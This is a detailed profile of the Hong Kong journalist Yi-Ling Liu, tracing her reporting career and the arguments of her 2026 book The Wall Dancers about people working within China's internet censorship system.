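# Yi-Ling Liu, journalist of Chinese technology and author of The Wall Dancers

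## Hong Kong, Yale and the first reporting jobs, to 2018

Yi-Ling Liu is a writer and editor from Hong Kong who covers Chinese technology and society, especially how the internet has changed people's lives in China. She has written for The New York Times Magazine, The New Yorker, Harper's and WIRED, and was China editor at Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West. Knopf published her book, *The Wall Dancers: Searching for Freedom and Connection on the Chinese Internet*, in February 2026. She lives in London, according to her Penguin Random House author page, and is a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

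Liu writes about how founders, engineers, writers and censors deal with the Chinese state from day to day, while readers who come to China through AI usually see comparisons of chips, model scores and spending. Her subject matters for AI because the companies behind Chinese chatbots answer to a state that had already spent two decades learning to manage websites, blogs and apps. In an interview with The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, Liu complained that foreign coverage of Chinese technology tends to portray China as either an economic juggernaut of boundless opportunity or a techno-authoritarian regime whose people have no agency. Neither matched the society she was living in, which she set out to document.

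### The system she writes about

The Great Firewall is China's system for blocking foreign websites. Morgan Sung, host of the KQED podcast Close All Tabs, dates China's first internet service provider to 1995 and the state's Golden Shield Project to 1997. The project blocked forbidden websites and certain foreign IP addresses, and used surveillance to flag and track people who posted politically sensitive material. Wired magazine coined the name "Great Firewall of China" the same year. Liu told Sung that officials faced a dilemma because the information that would support innovation could also unsettle the country.

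Blocking foreign sites does not control what people inside China write to each other, so the system grew to cover that too. In the Wire China interview, Liu describes the controls added to the filter. Regulators send companies directives on what may not appear. The companies employ tens of thousands of moderators to delete posts one by one, and AI does a growing share of the work. Users, who have grown up with the system, know by instinct where the limits are and stay within them without being told. Liu often uses "the firewall" to mean all of this.

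*Censors Life* (2026), an extract from her book in China Books Review, describes the lower end of the censorship hierarchy. Eric, a recent graduate, worked on a team of 120 editors at Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, whose censorship department was in Tianjin. Several state bodies above him, including the Ministry of State Security, could each set broad rules about what people could say. Internet activists collectively called these bodies "the Ministry of Truth", after George Orwell. The rules changed with the ministries' wishes, and people like Eric applied them by deleting content.

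Liu thinks the firewall's core purpose is to prevent collective action, and she judges it very successful at that. In her view, the state can let some criticism of officials through as long as nobody gathers or mobilises around it. If the aim was to stifle creative expression, she thinks it has failed. She describes the result as a walled garden with its own plants: Weibo where others have Twitter, WeChat where others have Facebook, and the chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao where others have ChatGPT, though she adds that none of these are true equivalents. People can get over the wall with a VPN, software that routes their traffic through another country, but this takes time, energy and money, and many never bother.

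Liu uses two terms from scholars of China, *fang* (opening) and *shou* (tightening), to describe how the state's enforcement of all this varies. She explained the mechanism in a talk at the Asia Society in New York, transcribed in China Books Review as *Yi-Ling Liu on the Changing Chinese Web* (2026). When the system becomes too rigid, calls for reform lead to a loosening, and when openness starts to look destabilising, the authorities reassert control. The mid-2010s were a period of *fang* for technology companies, when the state urged people to start businesses and venture capital flowed in. The 2021 crackdown on the industry was *shou*. Liu also sees the pattern in politics, where the freewheeling late 1980s ended in the Tiananmen crackdown.

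This theory does not specify how long a phase lasts or how far the state will go in either direction, so it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. It also fits a little awkwardly with the three eras into which Liu divided the history of the Chinese internet at an online event in December 2021, which Yale Daily News (2021) reported. In the "Ping-Pong Era", journalists tested the limits of their craft while staying within the law. In the "Spiritual Garden Era", the government increasingly restricted foreign services, and people in China came up with replacements. In the "Wall Nation" era, officials control the internet and shape its ideology. This sequence moves only towards control, and Liu told The Wire China that the wall is now stronger and more rigid than ever. The two schemes are compatible if the openings have been getting smaller, which seems to be roughly her view of online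 speech.

The phrase "dancing in shackles" (*daizhe tielian tiaowu*; Kuo, 2026) describes working under these conditions. In *Yi-Ling Liu on The Wall Dancers*, Liu told Kuo that journalists first used it in the early 2000s for reporting under state constraints, and that she later came across it among science fiction writers, hip-hop artists and software engineers. She gave the same origin to Wilkinson (2026), in *‘It’s a myth that Chinese internet users are mindless automatons’*. She prefers it to "dissident" because it implies a relationship in which both sides keep moving, and she took her book's title from it.

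The dating of the phrase rests on Liu's own account, but a journalist who worked at the state news agency Xinhua from 2004 to 2008 independently describes the practice. In Nieman Reports' *Moral Hazard*, the journalist recalls becoming adept at *chunqiu bifa*, the art of putting critical opinions into subtle wording. In one example from early 2013, The Beijing News ran a lifestyle story praising "southern porridge" when journalists at the liberal newspaper Southern Weekly, also known in English as Southern Weekend, went on strike over the censorship of their New Year's editorial. Readers understood the reference because the Chinese for porridge, *zhou*, sounds like the first character of "Weekend" in Southern Weekly's Chinese name.

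### The deleted passage

Liu first encountered Chinese censorship as a contributor to a state newspaper. She grew up in Hong Kong. Sung gives her birth year as 1995, two years before Britain returned the city to China. Hong Kong kept its own legal system and a free press, and every year people there held a vigil for the victims of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Mainland media could not cover the subject. Liu went to the vigils as a teenager. She also travelled to and from the mainland, and she described Hong Kong to Sung as a fault line between two systems that let her be both insider and outsider.

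Liu told the Asia Society audience that at 15, as an intern at a state media publication in Beijing, she wrote an article about Hong Kong literary magazines. The editor of one magazine had timed an issue to coincide with the June 4th anniversary. Liu's own editor told her the article was great, "but please no references to June 4th". She had known that the topic was off limits, but was stunned to see the restriction applied to her own writing. She was indignant, but also intrigued, because people on the mainland had to deal with this every day, and she wondered how anyone wrote truthfully under such conditions. She treats that moment as the beginning of the book. Nobody had given her a list of banned topics, and she told Sung that this vagueness makes the system powerful because, without a guidebook, most people censor themselves first.

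Liu (2013) told the story rather differently in *Tiptoeing around the Great Firewall of China*, an essay for the Yale student newspaper. In this version she was sixteen and writing for China Daily, a state-run newspaper. An editor first cut a short passage from her travel piece about Eastern Europe, which described the Czech crowds who shook their keys in Wenceslas Square to celebrate the fall of the Communist regime. Her next assignment, the article on literary magazines, quoted the editor of *Cha* as saying that the journal had deliberately published its China issue in June 2011, for the twenty-second anniversary of the massacre. That editor was Tammy Ho Lai-ming, whom China Daily's *Letters from Hong Kong* (2017) identifies as founding co-editor of the online journal, which dates from 2007. Liu's cursor hovered over the send button, and the essay ends with her sending the article with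 the quotation included.

The versions are fairly easy to reconcile. The reply that Liu recalled in 2026 picks up where the 2013 essay stops, and someone born in 1995 could have been 15 or 16 in the summer of 2011. The main difference is the order of events. In the later account, the June 4th passage is her first encounter with the censor, while in the essay she had already had one and sent the quotation deliberately to see what would happen. The essay is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and was written within a few years of the events.

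In most of the essay, Liu argues with herself about whether pushing a little is enough. Part of her wanted to tear up the paper and boycott it, and part wanted to let it go, which was close to her father's advice. He had lived through the Cultural Revolution, valued a stable China and trusted things to improve slowly. She contrasted Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner then in prison for demanding democratic reform, with the novelist Murong Xuecun, who called himself "a proactive eunuch" because he cut his own work before any censor could. She could not place herself with either, and she showed the same hesitation in her other early jobs. As an intern on World Insight, a weekly programme at the state broadcaster CCTV, she thought it futile to raise dissident activity in Xinjiang and asked for coverage of the Tunisian protests instead. The following summer she worked with Sony Pictures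 on a screenplay for a family comedy set in the Forbidden City, and tried to include some criticism of corruption and materialism.

She decided to learn how China worked so that one day she could "challenge and repair her from within". She had already raised the main objection herself: it is easy for someone who enjoys a free press in Hong Kong to be patient, and from outside her compromise might look like waiting passively for change. She does not answer this objection in the essay. She was still interested in change from within eight years later, when New America's *It’s a Dance. You Learn to be Nimble* (2021) introduced her book project about people who push for change from inside the firewall.

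### Yale, the Associated Press and the move to Beijing

Liu had always wanted to be a writer, and at first she wanted to write novels. She told the Asia Society audience that she gave up on fiction because it meant long stretches alone in a room, dreaming up characters, and she loved talking to real people. Journalism let her tell stories and talk to people.

Liu arrived at Yale considering a degree in English, Literature or Political Science, according to her Yale Daily News author page. She graduated in 2017; her publisher's biography mentions Yale but doesn't give her subject. Her articles for the paper ranged well beyond China, and one was about students who had transferred to Yale from a two-year, all-male college of 26 people on a ranch.

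Her longer commitment was to China Hands, a student magazine about China. She was an associate editor of the Spring 2014 issue (Vol. 2, Issue II), managing editor of the Spring 2015 issue, and one of two editors-in-chief of the Spring 2016 issue. In the 2016 editors' letter, Liu and four colleagues argued that their generation was forming the most important insights on China and deserved a platform. They wanted original reporting, personal narratives and rigorous analysis. The issue opened with an essay by an American teacher of half-Chinese descent in Xinjiang, whom shopkeepers and police took for a Uighur until she showed a US passport. Other articles covered Chinese feminism and new online slang. Because five people signed for the issue, it is weak evidence of Liu's own taste, but she later reported on both feminism and life online.

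In her last year at Yale, Liu won the Fritz Beebe Fellowship, a scholarship from the Overseas Press Club (OPC) Foundation, which helps students become foreign correspondents. She was one of 15 students who received awards at the Foundation's lunch on 24 February 2017 (Bouchard, 2017, *Blumenstein Tells OPC Foundation Scholars Foreign Reporting Is Crucial for Modern News*). According to the Foundation's summary, her winning essay described how a popular Taiwanese bookstore chain had to change its product mix after opening its first branch in mainland China. The Foundation also announced a fellowship for her with the Associated Press (AP) in Beijing.

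She did her fellowship at the agency's Hong Kong office instead, according to the OPC Foundation's 2026 notice, *Yi-Ling Liu’s book “The Wall Dancers”*, and NYU Journalism's *Yi-Ling Liu*, a biography from her Beijing years. Neither explains the change or names a story she wrote there. The Wire China's introduction to its interview says she covered AI and Chinese society for the AP. The NYU biography, written much closer to the time of the job, mentions no AI work, so The Wire China's description may partly reflect her current work. The NYU biography also says she designed narrative workshops for high-school students in Japan, France and the United States.

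The date of Liu's move to the mainland is slightly unclear. She told The Wire China that she decided in 2017 to move to China, and later in the same interview said she first moved there that year. The Foundation lists her as working for the AP in Hong Kong and then freelancing in Beijing from 2018 to 2022. These accounts can both be true if she made the decision in 2017, the year she graduated, and arrived late that year or early in 2018. It is safest to date her decision to 2017 and the start of her freelance work in Beijing to 2018. By March 2019, when NYU Journalism (2019) announced a reporting award for her, she was a Beijing-based freelancer with work in the Economist and the Guardian. She had proposed to write about social media in China for the award.

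## Reporting from Beijing and editing at Rest of World, 2018 to 2023

Hip-hop was one of Liu's first subjects when she started freelancing in China. In 2017 a television contest called The Rap of China brought the underground genre a national audience. In January 2018 the state media regulator told broadcasters not to feature hip-hop culture or guests with tattoos. Liu travelled that year to Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, and on 29 August Guernica, a non-profit magazine of art and politics, published her report *Chengdu Cool: The Rise of Sichuan's Homegrown Hip Hop*. She wrote about a new generation of playful, provocative rappers with a distinct regional sound, and asked whether they could stay cool as censorship tightened.

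In *The Cradle of Chinese Hip-Hop*, Liu (2026) looked back on the trip through her own photographs. At a concert by Vinida Weng, a rapper from Fuzhou, fans chanted the lyrics back and waved their phones like torches, and she realized that hip-hop in China was inseparable from the mobile internet. Another evening she followed a young man through the back door of a karaoke parlour in a shuttered mall and down to a basement fight club, where disco balls hung over the boxing ring. She also interviewed the six members of a crew called HuStar in the apartment where they lived and made music together.

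Only one of the six came from Sichuan, so "homegrown" is only partly accurate. By 2018 Chengdu was also attracting rappers from elsewhere, and the other five had come from places as far apart as Hong Kong, Gansu and Lhasa.

In its introduction to *Have Money Daddy*, an extract from Liu's book, the magazine Equator says that the state first banned hip-hop, then courted it, and now uses it in propaganda. The restrictions of 2018 did not stop the music from growing. In the summer of 2025, SKAI ISYOURGOD, a rapper from Guangdong, became the first Chinese artist to overtake the pop star Jay Chou in monthly Spotify streams. *Shou* and *fang* describe the ban and the later thaw, but they don't quite cover the state's adoption of music it had tried to keep off television.

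Liu also profiled the Chinese-American rapper Bohan Phoenix in *Slow Burn*, for LARB China Channel, the China site of the Los Angeles Review of Books. It opens with him stretched out on a divan in a Beijing hotel room, worn out from promoting an album and wearing a gold earring that had belonged to his grandmother. Details like these require close access to the subject, which Liu was refused for the most important article of her freelance years.

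### The Blued article

In 2019, Liu won the Matthew Power Literary Reporting Award, which came with $12,500 to research and write one long article. NYU's Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute, which runs the award, received more than 90 applications that year. The award commemorates Matthew Power, a journalist who died in March 2014 while on assignment in Uganda, and more than 650 of his friends, relatives and colleagues have contributed to its fund. Liu had proposed to write about Chinese social media, and she narrowed the subject to one app.

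Blued is a dating app for gay men, the largest in the world according to New America, an American think tank that later gave Liu a fellowship. Its founder, Ma Baoli, had been a policeman in the northern city of Qinhuangdao and had run an underground gay website for years. He appears in the article as Geng Le, the pseudonym he used online, and under his real name in Liu's book, where he is one of the main characters.

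Zhao Ke, who produces a gay magazine in China, explained Blued's appeal in Attitude's *A bolt from the Blued*. When Blued entered the market in 2012, Chinese men already had American apps such as Jack'd, but using them required English, which people in small towns rarely knew. Zhao also said that no rule forbids a gay magazine or a Pride march, but the authorities refuse every request for permission. He could not get a publishing licence, so LGBT organisations and gay bars gave his magazine away. Blued, meanwhile, was growing into a large business. That contrast gave Liu a good subject, as did the policeman who became a technology magnate.

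In 2019 she approached Blued's public relations team about profiling Ma for The New York Times Magazine. After three weeks of negotiations, the company turned her down "very kindly and gently", she said in the Asia Society talk that China Books Review transcribed. She was disappointed but thought the story was too good to drop.

She decided to do a write-around, a profile based on interviews with people who know the subject. Her model was Gay Talese, the American journalist who wrote a celebrated 1966 magazine profile of Frank Sinatra by talking to the people around him, because Sinatra would not give him an interview. Liu interviewed Blued's users, investors and former employees, and then went beyond the company to people who worked in LGBT civil society in Beijing or belonged to the city's queer communities.

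*How a Dating App Helped a Generation of Chinese Come Out of the Closet* appeared on 5 March 2020. Liu thinks the refusal gave her a much better story, because the business profile she had planned became a portrait of "an online queer ecosystem". There is a good argument for this, though she is judging her own work. According to New America's summary, the article's larger claim is that the rise of the Chinese internet economy radically transformed LGBTQ life. To find out how the app changed people's lives, a reporter has to ask its users, and Liu might have spoken to fewer of them if she had spent those months following Ma around his office.

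The method also has drawbacks. Investors have an interest in a company's reputation, former employees may have grudges, and a reporter who cannot reach the founder cannot ask him to respond to their accounts. Liu could draw on public statements, since many of the people she has written about, Ma included, had already told much of their story on social media and in the Chinese press, but such statements are a poor check on the people who made them. She describes herself as a scavenger who gathers details from these sources and weaves them together, and says she never saw herself as an investigative reporter digging for scoops.

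The headline is probably overstated. Zhao told Attitude that most people in China were not ready to come out, and that many users kept their faces out of their profile pictures because being recognised was risky, especially in the countryside. Blued presumably let these men meet others like themselves while staying in the closet everywhere else, which is a large change in someone's life but not the one the headline describes.

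After publication, Liu went back to Ma and asked whether she could profile him for her book, and he agreed. She says that by then he could see she cared about the story and wasn't going to go away.

### Hong Kong and science fiction

Liu's next long article was about her home city, and this time she wrote openly from her own position. *Dream State*, in the May 2020 issue of Harper's, followed the Hong Kong protests from June 2019, when people took to the streets against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. According to the summary of Harper's Magazine's podcast *Dream State, with Yi-Ling Liu* (2020), the protesters settled on five demands: complete withdrawal of the bill, an independent inquiry into police brutality, an end to calling them rioters, the release of those arrested, and universal suffrage. They made decisions through encrypted chat apps and borrowed tactics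 from older movements, including anticommunist activism in Eastern Europe.

Liu's parents came from the mainland. This was unremarkable when she was a child, but as more mainland tourists arrived, more people in Hong Kong came to see mainlanders as rude and uncivilised, and some called them "locusts". Liu wrote as a Hong Konger with a mainlander's name, which helped her see that people in the city were demanding democratic rights while some of their neighbours looked down on families like hers. A purely admiring account could easily have left this out. On the podcast she also discussed the generational rift within the movement, the role of surveillance in the protests, and the xenophobia spread with Covid-19.

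Harper's presented the article as showing that changes far more sweeping than the five demands were possible. Instead, Beijing imposed a sweeping national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, and open protest largely ended.

For WIRED, Liu profiled Chen Qiufan, a science fiction writer who had worked at Google and who also appears in her book. In an interview with New America in May 2021, she said that she and Chen were both trying to write truthfully and creatively in the same environment, which drew them both to the digital divide, automation, and a growing turn towards the spiritual. But she said a novelist can hide in ambiguity, because speculative fiction allows several readings, while a nonfiction writer has to be direct.

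Liu said that she and the novelists worked under "similar constraints", which seems only partly true. Publishers in China have to satisfy censors before a novel can reach readers there. Liu was writing in English for magazines in the United States, whose editors did not answer to those censors. The state could still put pressure on her, since she and many of the people she interviewed lived in Beijing. But the risk to her came mostly from what she reported and whom she quoted, and a vaguer style would not have removed it.

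### The Rest of World column

By then Liu also had a column at Rest of World about how the internet was changing ordinary lives in China. She told New America that she avoided "big-picture geopolitics" and wrote about people at ground level. She did not consider her subjects marginal, since each affected the everyday lives of many others.

Her columns usually began with one incident that reflected the current mood, which she then connected to a structural problem. She used a protest by couriers for Meituan, a food delivery company, to write about how companies use algorithms to exploit workers, and the growing popularity of an online psychology app to write about China's mental health crisis. This is a sensible way to interest readers abroad who have never heard of Meituan, but it means the second half of the column has to supply most of the evidence. One protest cannot show how common a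 grievance is, and a popular app may mean that more people are unwell or just that more are willing to ask for help.

Because Liu often wrote about feminism and LGBTQ+ rights, New America asked how she balanced telling a compelling story with keeping her sources and herself safe. "To be honest, everything is sensitive today," she said. She thought those two topics ranked fairly low among the state's sensitivities and were not explicitly confrontational. She also tried to read "the shifting winds" and adapt quickly.

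This answer covers how to choose subjects and judge the moment. It is less useful to the people she quoted, who could not move on to another topic once an article was out. A ranking of sensitive topics can also go out of date quickly. Liu told the Asia Society audience that in China one gay dating app could list on a stock exchange in New York and another could be shut down the following year. A source who spoke freely might regret it if conditions tightened, which neither the source nor the reporter could predict.

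Three days after the interview, on 14 May 2021, The New Yorker published Liu's essay on China's "involuted" generation. *Neijuan*, or involution, is a Chinese term for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. The post *are you involuted?* on Shenzhen Noted, a blog about life in Shenzhen, summarises her account of overworked, burned-out young people who have no hope that life will improve, because hard work seems to bring them only more pointless work. The blogger adds that talk of *neijuan* was everywhere in Shenzhen at the time, which gives some independent support to Liu's choice of subject.

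Liu returned to this vocabulary in an essay about Chinese terms for burnout and for the push to get ahead. According to a summary in Perfect for Roquefort Cheese's February 2023 blog post, *内卷 (10. 543)*, *neijuan* comes from a theory that rice-growing societies put so much labour into keeping up their yields that they failed to change technologically or politically. Young Chinese people now use the word to complain about overwork and inequality, in a country with the second-largest number of billionaires and 600 million people living on less than $150 a month. Their mascot is a student at Tsinghua University, one of the country's most prestigious, who was photographed with his laptop balanced on the handlebars of his bicycle. Other phrases that once expressed ambition now express despair. Liu used the word much as she used an incident in the column, as something small that many people recognised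 and that led to a larger problem.

### Her bylines before 2024

Biographies of Liu list many publications, most of which can be matched to an article. TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology, also has an author page for her. The New Yorker essay dates from 2021, but NYU's journalism institute already listed "the New Yorker online" among her outlets in 2019, so she had presumably written for its website before. Her biographies also list The Economist, The Guardian and Foreign Policy without naming any articles, which makes these credits less certain but is no reason to doubt them. The New York Review of Books published her essay *Planet TikTok* after this period, on 9 July 2024.

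Yi-Ling Liu and Yi Liu, a former New York-based staff writer at The Wire China, are different journalists. They are easy to confuse because The Wire China interviewed Yi-Ling Liu about her book. Yi Liu's author page there also includes an article on Chinese companies expanding abroad, a trend Yi-Ling Liu has spoken about.

### China editor

Rest of World eventually hired Liu, its columnist, as China editor. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, reported that she would start "in January" but did not give the year. It must have been 2022 or 2023, because she was still a columnist in May 2021 and left in the autumn of 2023. The OPC Foundation says she freelanced in Beijing from 2018 to 2022, which points slightly towards 2023 but also fits 2022 if she stopped freelancing in the first weeks of that year. She was therefore an editor there for either about ten months or nearly two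 years.

Publications seldom credit an article's editor, so it is hard to say which stories Liu shaped. During her time on the desk, in May 2023, Rest of World hired Caiwei Chen as its China reporter (Roush, 2023, *Rest of World hires Chen as China reporter*). Chen was born in Xiangyang, in central China, and had a master's degree in oral history from Columbia University. She had written about the Chinese internet for Wired and the South China Morning Post, contributed to Chaoyang Trap, a newsletter about everyday life online, and hosted a Mandarin podcast about how internet cultures change. Chen's interests were close to those of Liu's column, though it is not clear how much say Liu had in hiring her.

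On 30 October 2023, *Rest of World China editor set to depart* (Ahmed, 2023) reported that Liu had announced in a post on X that she was leaving to concentrate on her book. Talking Biz News had described her as "currently finishing" the book when she took the job, but it came out more than two years after she left.

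## The Wall Dancers: how it was made, what it argues and how it was received

Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast on China, remembers discussing the idea of "wall dancers" with Liu in Beijing in 2019. In 2021 she became one of ten National Fellows at New America, with the book as her project. She told New America that May that Chinese cyberspace could feel like a carnival and a cage at once, and that her wall dancers were people pushing for change and openness from inside the Great Firewall.

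That December, the Yale Daily News reported that Penguin Press would publish the book, but Knopf published it. Both are imprints of Penguin Random House, so the book may have moved from one to the other, or the newspaper may have named the wrong one. Neither Liu nor the publisher seems to have explained the difference.

Penguin Random House (2026) lists the book at 336 pages, published on 3 February 2026. Bonnier Books gives the same date for the British hardback, from its Ithaka imprint, but a note to Liu's extract in Equator gives 7 February. Pan Macmillan in South Africa lists another Ithaka edition, presumably the paperback, for 14 January 2027.

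Neither publisher advertises a mainland Chinese edition, and censors there would be very unlikely to approve a book that quotes their own directives. Liu told The Wire China that her intended readers form concentric circles, with herself at the centre, then people who see themselves as wall dancers, then readers abroad who know little about China. Many people in the second circle live behind the firewall, and to read the book they would need good English and a way to get a copy.

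### Finding the people and rebuilding the scenes

Liu looked for her subjects at the edges of Chinese society, where she thought people dealt with the state most inventively. She also wanted people who knew how the centre worked. Ma Baoli had been a policeman, Lü Pin had worked for a state newspaper, Chen Qiufan worked at Google, and the rapper Kafe Hu ran an ordinary business. In *We Are All Wall Dancers Now*, an interview with Afra Wang (2026), Liu said this made them both idealistic and pragmatic, because they could change how they spoke to suit who was listening.

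She had also considered people in the environmental and labour movements, but left them out to concentrate on the underground. This probably makes the dance look a little easier than it is, because the state worries most about people who organise, and only Lü Pin, of the five main figures, was mainly an organiser.

Liu spent months or years researching each world before she approached anyone in it. For hip-hop alone, she interviewed at least a dozen artists besides Kafe Hu, as well as people who understood the industry, and tracked them all in what she called a massive spreadsheet. After that, she spent much of her time asking her subjects for details missing from stories they had already told in public.

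Liu's best example is Ma's discovery of *Beijing Story*, a gay romance published online in 1998. He had told the story hundreds of times, usually in two sentences. Liu had him go over it repeatedly, asking where the internet café was, who was sitting next to him, what colour the sky was and whether he cried. In the full scene she wrote from his answers, Ma, a closeted policeman, reads through the night and learns that he is not alone.

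But Ma was describing a night more than twenty years earlier. Someone who answers the same questions several times may begin to fill gaps in their memory with what was probably there, and nobody else can check details like the colour of the sky. The central fact is more reliable, since Ma had been telling it for years before Liu asked.

Liu did not want to write a memoir, but she had too much of a personal stake in the story to pretend she was a detached observer. In an Asia Society talk transcribed by China Books Review, she said she was "maybe like a 0.5 subject or maybe even a 0.2 subject". She appears in the book where her own position might affect how readers understand events, and her disappointment shows as hopes for the Chinese internet fade. In 2010 she too had believed that people in China were gaining more room to speak.

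She also said in the same talk that she censors herself, mostly for fear of harming the people she writes about, and readers cannot tell what she left out for this reason. Lü Pin was wary of meeting in person, and Liu writes in the book that the specific details that bring a journalist's story to life can put an activist at greater risk.

### Ma Baoli and the premier

When Ma Baoli first went online, China still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. He later went into business, inspired by the success of Jack Ma, the English teacher who founded Alibaba. Ma Baoli's police career had taught him how officials talk, which helped him build Blued within the limits they set.

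One of Liu's favourite scenes in the book is Ma's meeting with Premier Li Keqiang. As she retold it at the Asia Society, Ma shook Li's hand and said, "Greetings, Premier. I run a gay dating app." Li answered, "Thank you, comrade."

*Tongzhi*, the Chinese word for "comrade", is the Communist Party's traditional form of address, but queer people in China have adopted it to mean "gay", as in Beijing Comrade, the pen name of *Beijing Story*'s anonymous author. Premier Li presumably meant the word in the official sense, as a courtesy to a useful entrepreneur, but anyone who knew the other meaning also heard him call a gay man gay.

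Neither man breaks a rule in this exchange. Ma says openly what he does and presents it as a business, and Li replies with the most orthodox word available. Ma received a sign of approval from the second most powerful man in China, but it brought no new law or change of policy. Officials could withdraw such approval as informally as they had given it. Wang told Liu that the handshake now feels like a time capsule.

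Ma stepped down from Blued as the state tightened its regulation of technology companies and became less tolerant of LGBTQ people. He had led 800 people in a glass-walled office. When Liu visited him again, he was working with a dozen friends in a cluttered space the size of a two-bedroom apartment, planning how to sell jackets and snacks. He told her about a recurring dream in which he goes back to the police bureau and cannot find his office.

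### A feminist, a rapper and a novelist

Lü Pin's story shows more clearly where the state's tolerance ends. She left the state women's newspaper because she found it stifling, and founded Feminist Voices, which began as something like an email thread. In Literary Hub's *Yi-Ling Liu on Internet Censorship in China and the U.S.*, Liu says the publication became much more influential once Lü moved it to Weibo. Young women who would otherwise never have met found each other there, then gathered in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai and campaigned against domestic violence, sexual harassment and workplace discrimination.

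In 2015 the authorities cracked down on five young activists who became known as the Feminist Five. Lü was in New York at the time and decided not to go back. She had reached her readers through a single account on the platform, so the censors could cut her off from them by deleting it. She told Liu that losing it was "like having a part of myself die before my eyes". The movement continued after she went into exile, and when #MeToo reached China, women got past the censors by writing it as "rice bunny", which is pronounced *mi tu* in Mandarin.

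Kafe Hu, whose stage name is a play on the Chinese for "coffee pot", grew up in Sichuan as an Eminem fan. He wanted to escape what he called a "conveyor belt future" of good grades, a steady job, an apartment and a wife. He moved to Chengdu and learned how provocative a rapper was allowed to be. Officials pressed rappers to sound more patriotic. Because rappers needed television and concerts to make a living, the state could change their music without arresting them.

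Hu's views also changed. In 2020 he told Liu that he no longer needed the American dream, and that he distrusted American criticism of China because the United States had a bad government of its own. His example suggests that people who push for more freedom in China don't necessarily want their country to become more like America.

Chen Qiufan, also known as Stanley Chan, writes science fiction about the damage technology does. His novel *Waste Tide* is set on an island where migrant workers process the world's discarded electronics. In "The Fish of Lijiang", a burnt-out office worker visits a tourist town and finds that even the blue sky is artificial.

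By the mid-2010s the government had decided that science fiction could advertise Chinese imagination abroad. According to the review in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, Chen tells officials that the genre encourages innovation, and his publishers tell him what he can write. He can work with both because his stories don't commit him to a political side. But the state can also use him, and it is hard to tell from outside which of them benefits more.

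### The censor

Eric Liu (Liu Lipeng), the Weibo censor, joined the company in 2011 because he needed a job, though he had never heard of it. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Liu, 2026) describes his work there. Software automatically blocked posts containing phrases such as "Tiananmen massacre" and marked milder words, such as "government", in orange for a person to judge. Each editor handled about 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds, and earned 3,000 yuan (about $490) a month. Managers hired only men for his team because they believed women lacked the stamina for night shifts.

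The companies received directives but no official list of banned words, so each built its own list and tried to guess what else the authorities would object to. A company that guessed wrong could be fined, suspended or closed. During riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities shut down several of Weibo's competitors for failing to censor quickly enough. Weibo, which people later praised for its free speech, thus became the largest microblogging platform partly because it was good at censorship.

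On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Users reposted one passenger's call for help more than 100,000 times in ten hours. The directives required the media to run heartwarming stories about blood donors and not to investigate the causes of the crash. Eric's team could not keep up, and public anger grew until Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised an inquiry.

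Eric had thought he was protecting users from harmful content. After the crash, he sometimes let through posts that he knew crossed a line. Weibo needed human judgment to catch new euphemisms, which gave censors some room to disobey, although one man's exceptions among millions of posts can't have changed much. He moved to the United States in 2020 and now edits for a news site founded by a Chinese human rights activist.

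### What Liu argues

In an extract from the introduction to *The Wall Dancers*, published by the Orwell Foundation, Liu (2026) complains that outsiders allow a Chinese person only two identities, apologist for the regime or dissident. She counters this view with two of her metaphors, the walled garden and the dancer, who sometimes provokes the state and sometimes cooperates with it.

The book gives plenty of evidence that the internet behind China's firewall is lively. Users mocked the censors with the "grass mud horse", an alpaca whose Chinese name sounds like an obscenity, and pitted it against the "river crab", whose name sounds like the official word for "harmony". Liu also cites a 2010 estimate by Harvard's Berkman Center that less than 3% of people in countries that censor the internet used tools to get around the blocks. Some of those who stayed behind the firewall may have had little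 choice, but she says Chinese platforms met most people's needs at least as well as foreign ones did.

Liu's preference for "dancer" over "dissident" works well for most of the period she covers. Jacobin's *How China's Counterculture Went Online* (2026) points out that none of the main figures began as opponents of the government, and that all of them came into conflict with the state while trying to express themselves. "Dissident" would have been the wrong word for Ma at Blued or for Chen at any time. The word fits Lü and Eric better today, since both live in exile. "Dancer" also understates the state's power, because it suggests that either partner can walk away, when only the state controls the police.

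The term can also become too broad. Wang suggested to Liu that everyone on the Chinese internet has to dance, even Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator whose account was suspended in 2024. Liu's own definition is narrower and more useful, because if everyone who avoids trouble is a dancer, the word no longer distinguishes the people she wrote about, who wanted more openness.

### The Chinese and American internets

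Liu was surprised by how much the American internet resembled the Chinese one by the time she finished the book. "That was not how this book was supposed to end," she told the Asia Society audience. Weibo had once seemed a sign that free speech was coming, and Twitter a force that could topple regimes, but she thinks trolls and nationalists now dominate both. She sees people in both countries retreating from public discussion. American technology executives aligned themselves with the Trump administration after the 2025 inauguration, which she compares to the long interdependence between Chinese companies and the Party.

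TikTok is her most topical example. In January 2026 its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, agreed to transfer the app's American operations to a group of American and international investors, including Oracle. Wang said that users then searched for words such as "Epstein" and found an empty feed. Liu asked whether the new owners' ties to political power meant that TikTok now existed "behind new walls". Her question is fair, but an empty search page is weak evidence of censorship, because a technical fault or an ordinary moderation rule could also produce one. Evidence of Chinese-style censorship would have to show that someone in government had asked for it, or that the owners had acted to please the government.

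An audience member asked Liu whether the Chinese internet was in some ways freer. "I want to say no," she replied. She called it very unfree in many ways, but added that Chinese users at least know about the walls around them, while Americans tend to assume their own internet is open.

This answer limits the comparison a good deal. Both internets can have trolls, addictive feeds and obliging executives, yet differ enormously in what happens to someone who posts the wrong thing. Chinese regulators issue binding orders and can close a company that disobeys. An American who distrusts TikTok can open another app, or read a foreign newspaper without a VPN. Liu is more convincing when she describes a trend, and her slogan that Americans "are going to have to learn to be wall dancers, too" makes most sense as a warning. Her modest advice is to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to decide in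 advance which lines you won't cross, and to build communities across borders.

Liu's advice that Americans learn from wall dancers is also in some tension with her dislike of "China-maxxing", the recent fashion among young Westerners for declaring themselves Chinese and admiring China's trains and robots. She dislikes it because she thinks Americans are using China as a mirror for their own frustrations. Her advice also uses China as a mirror, although it follows years of reporting.

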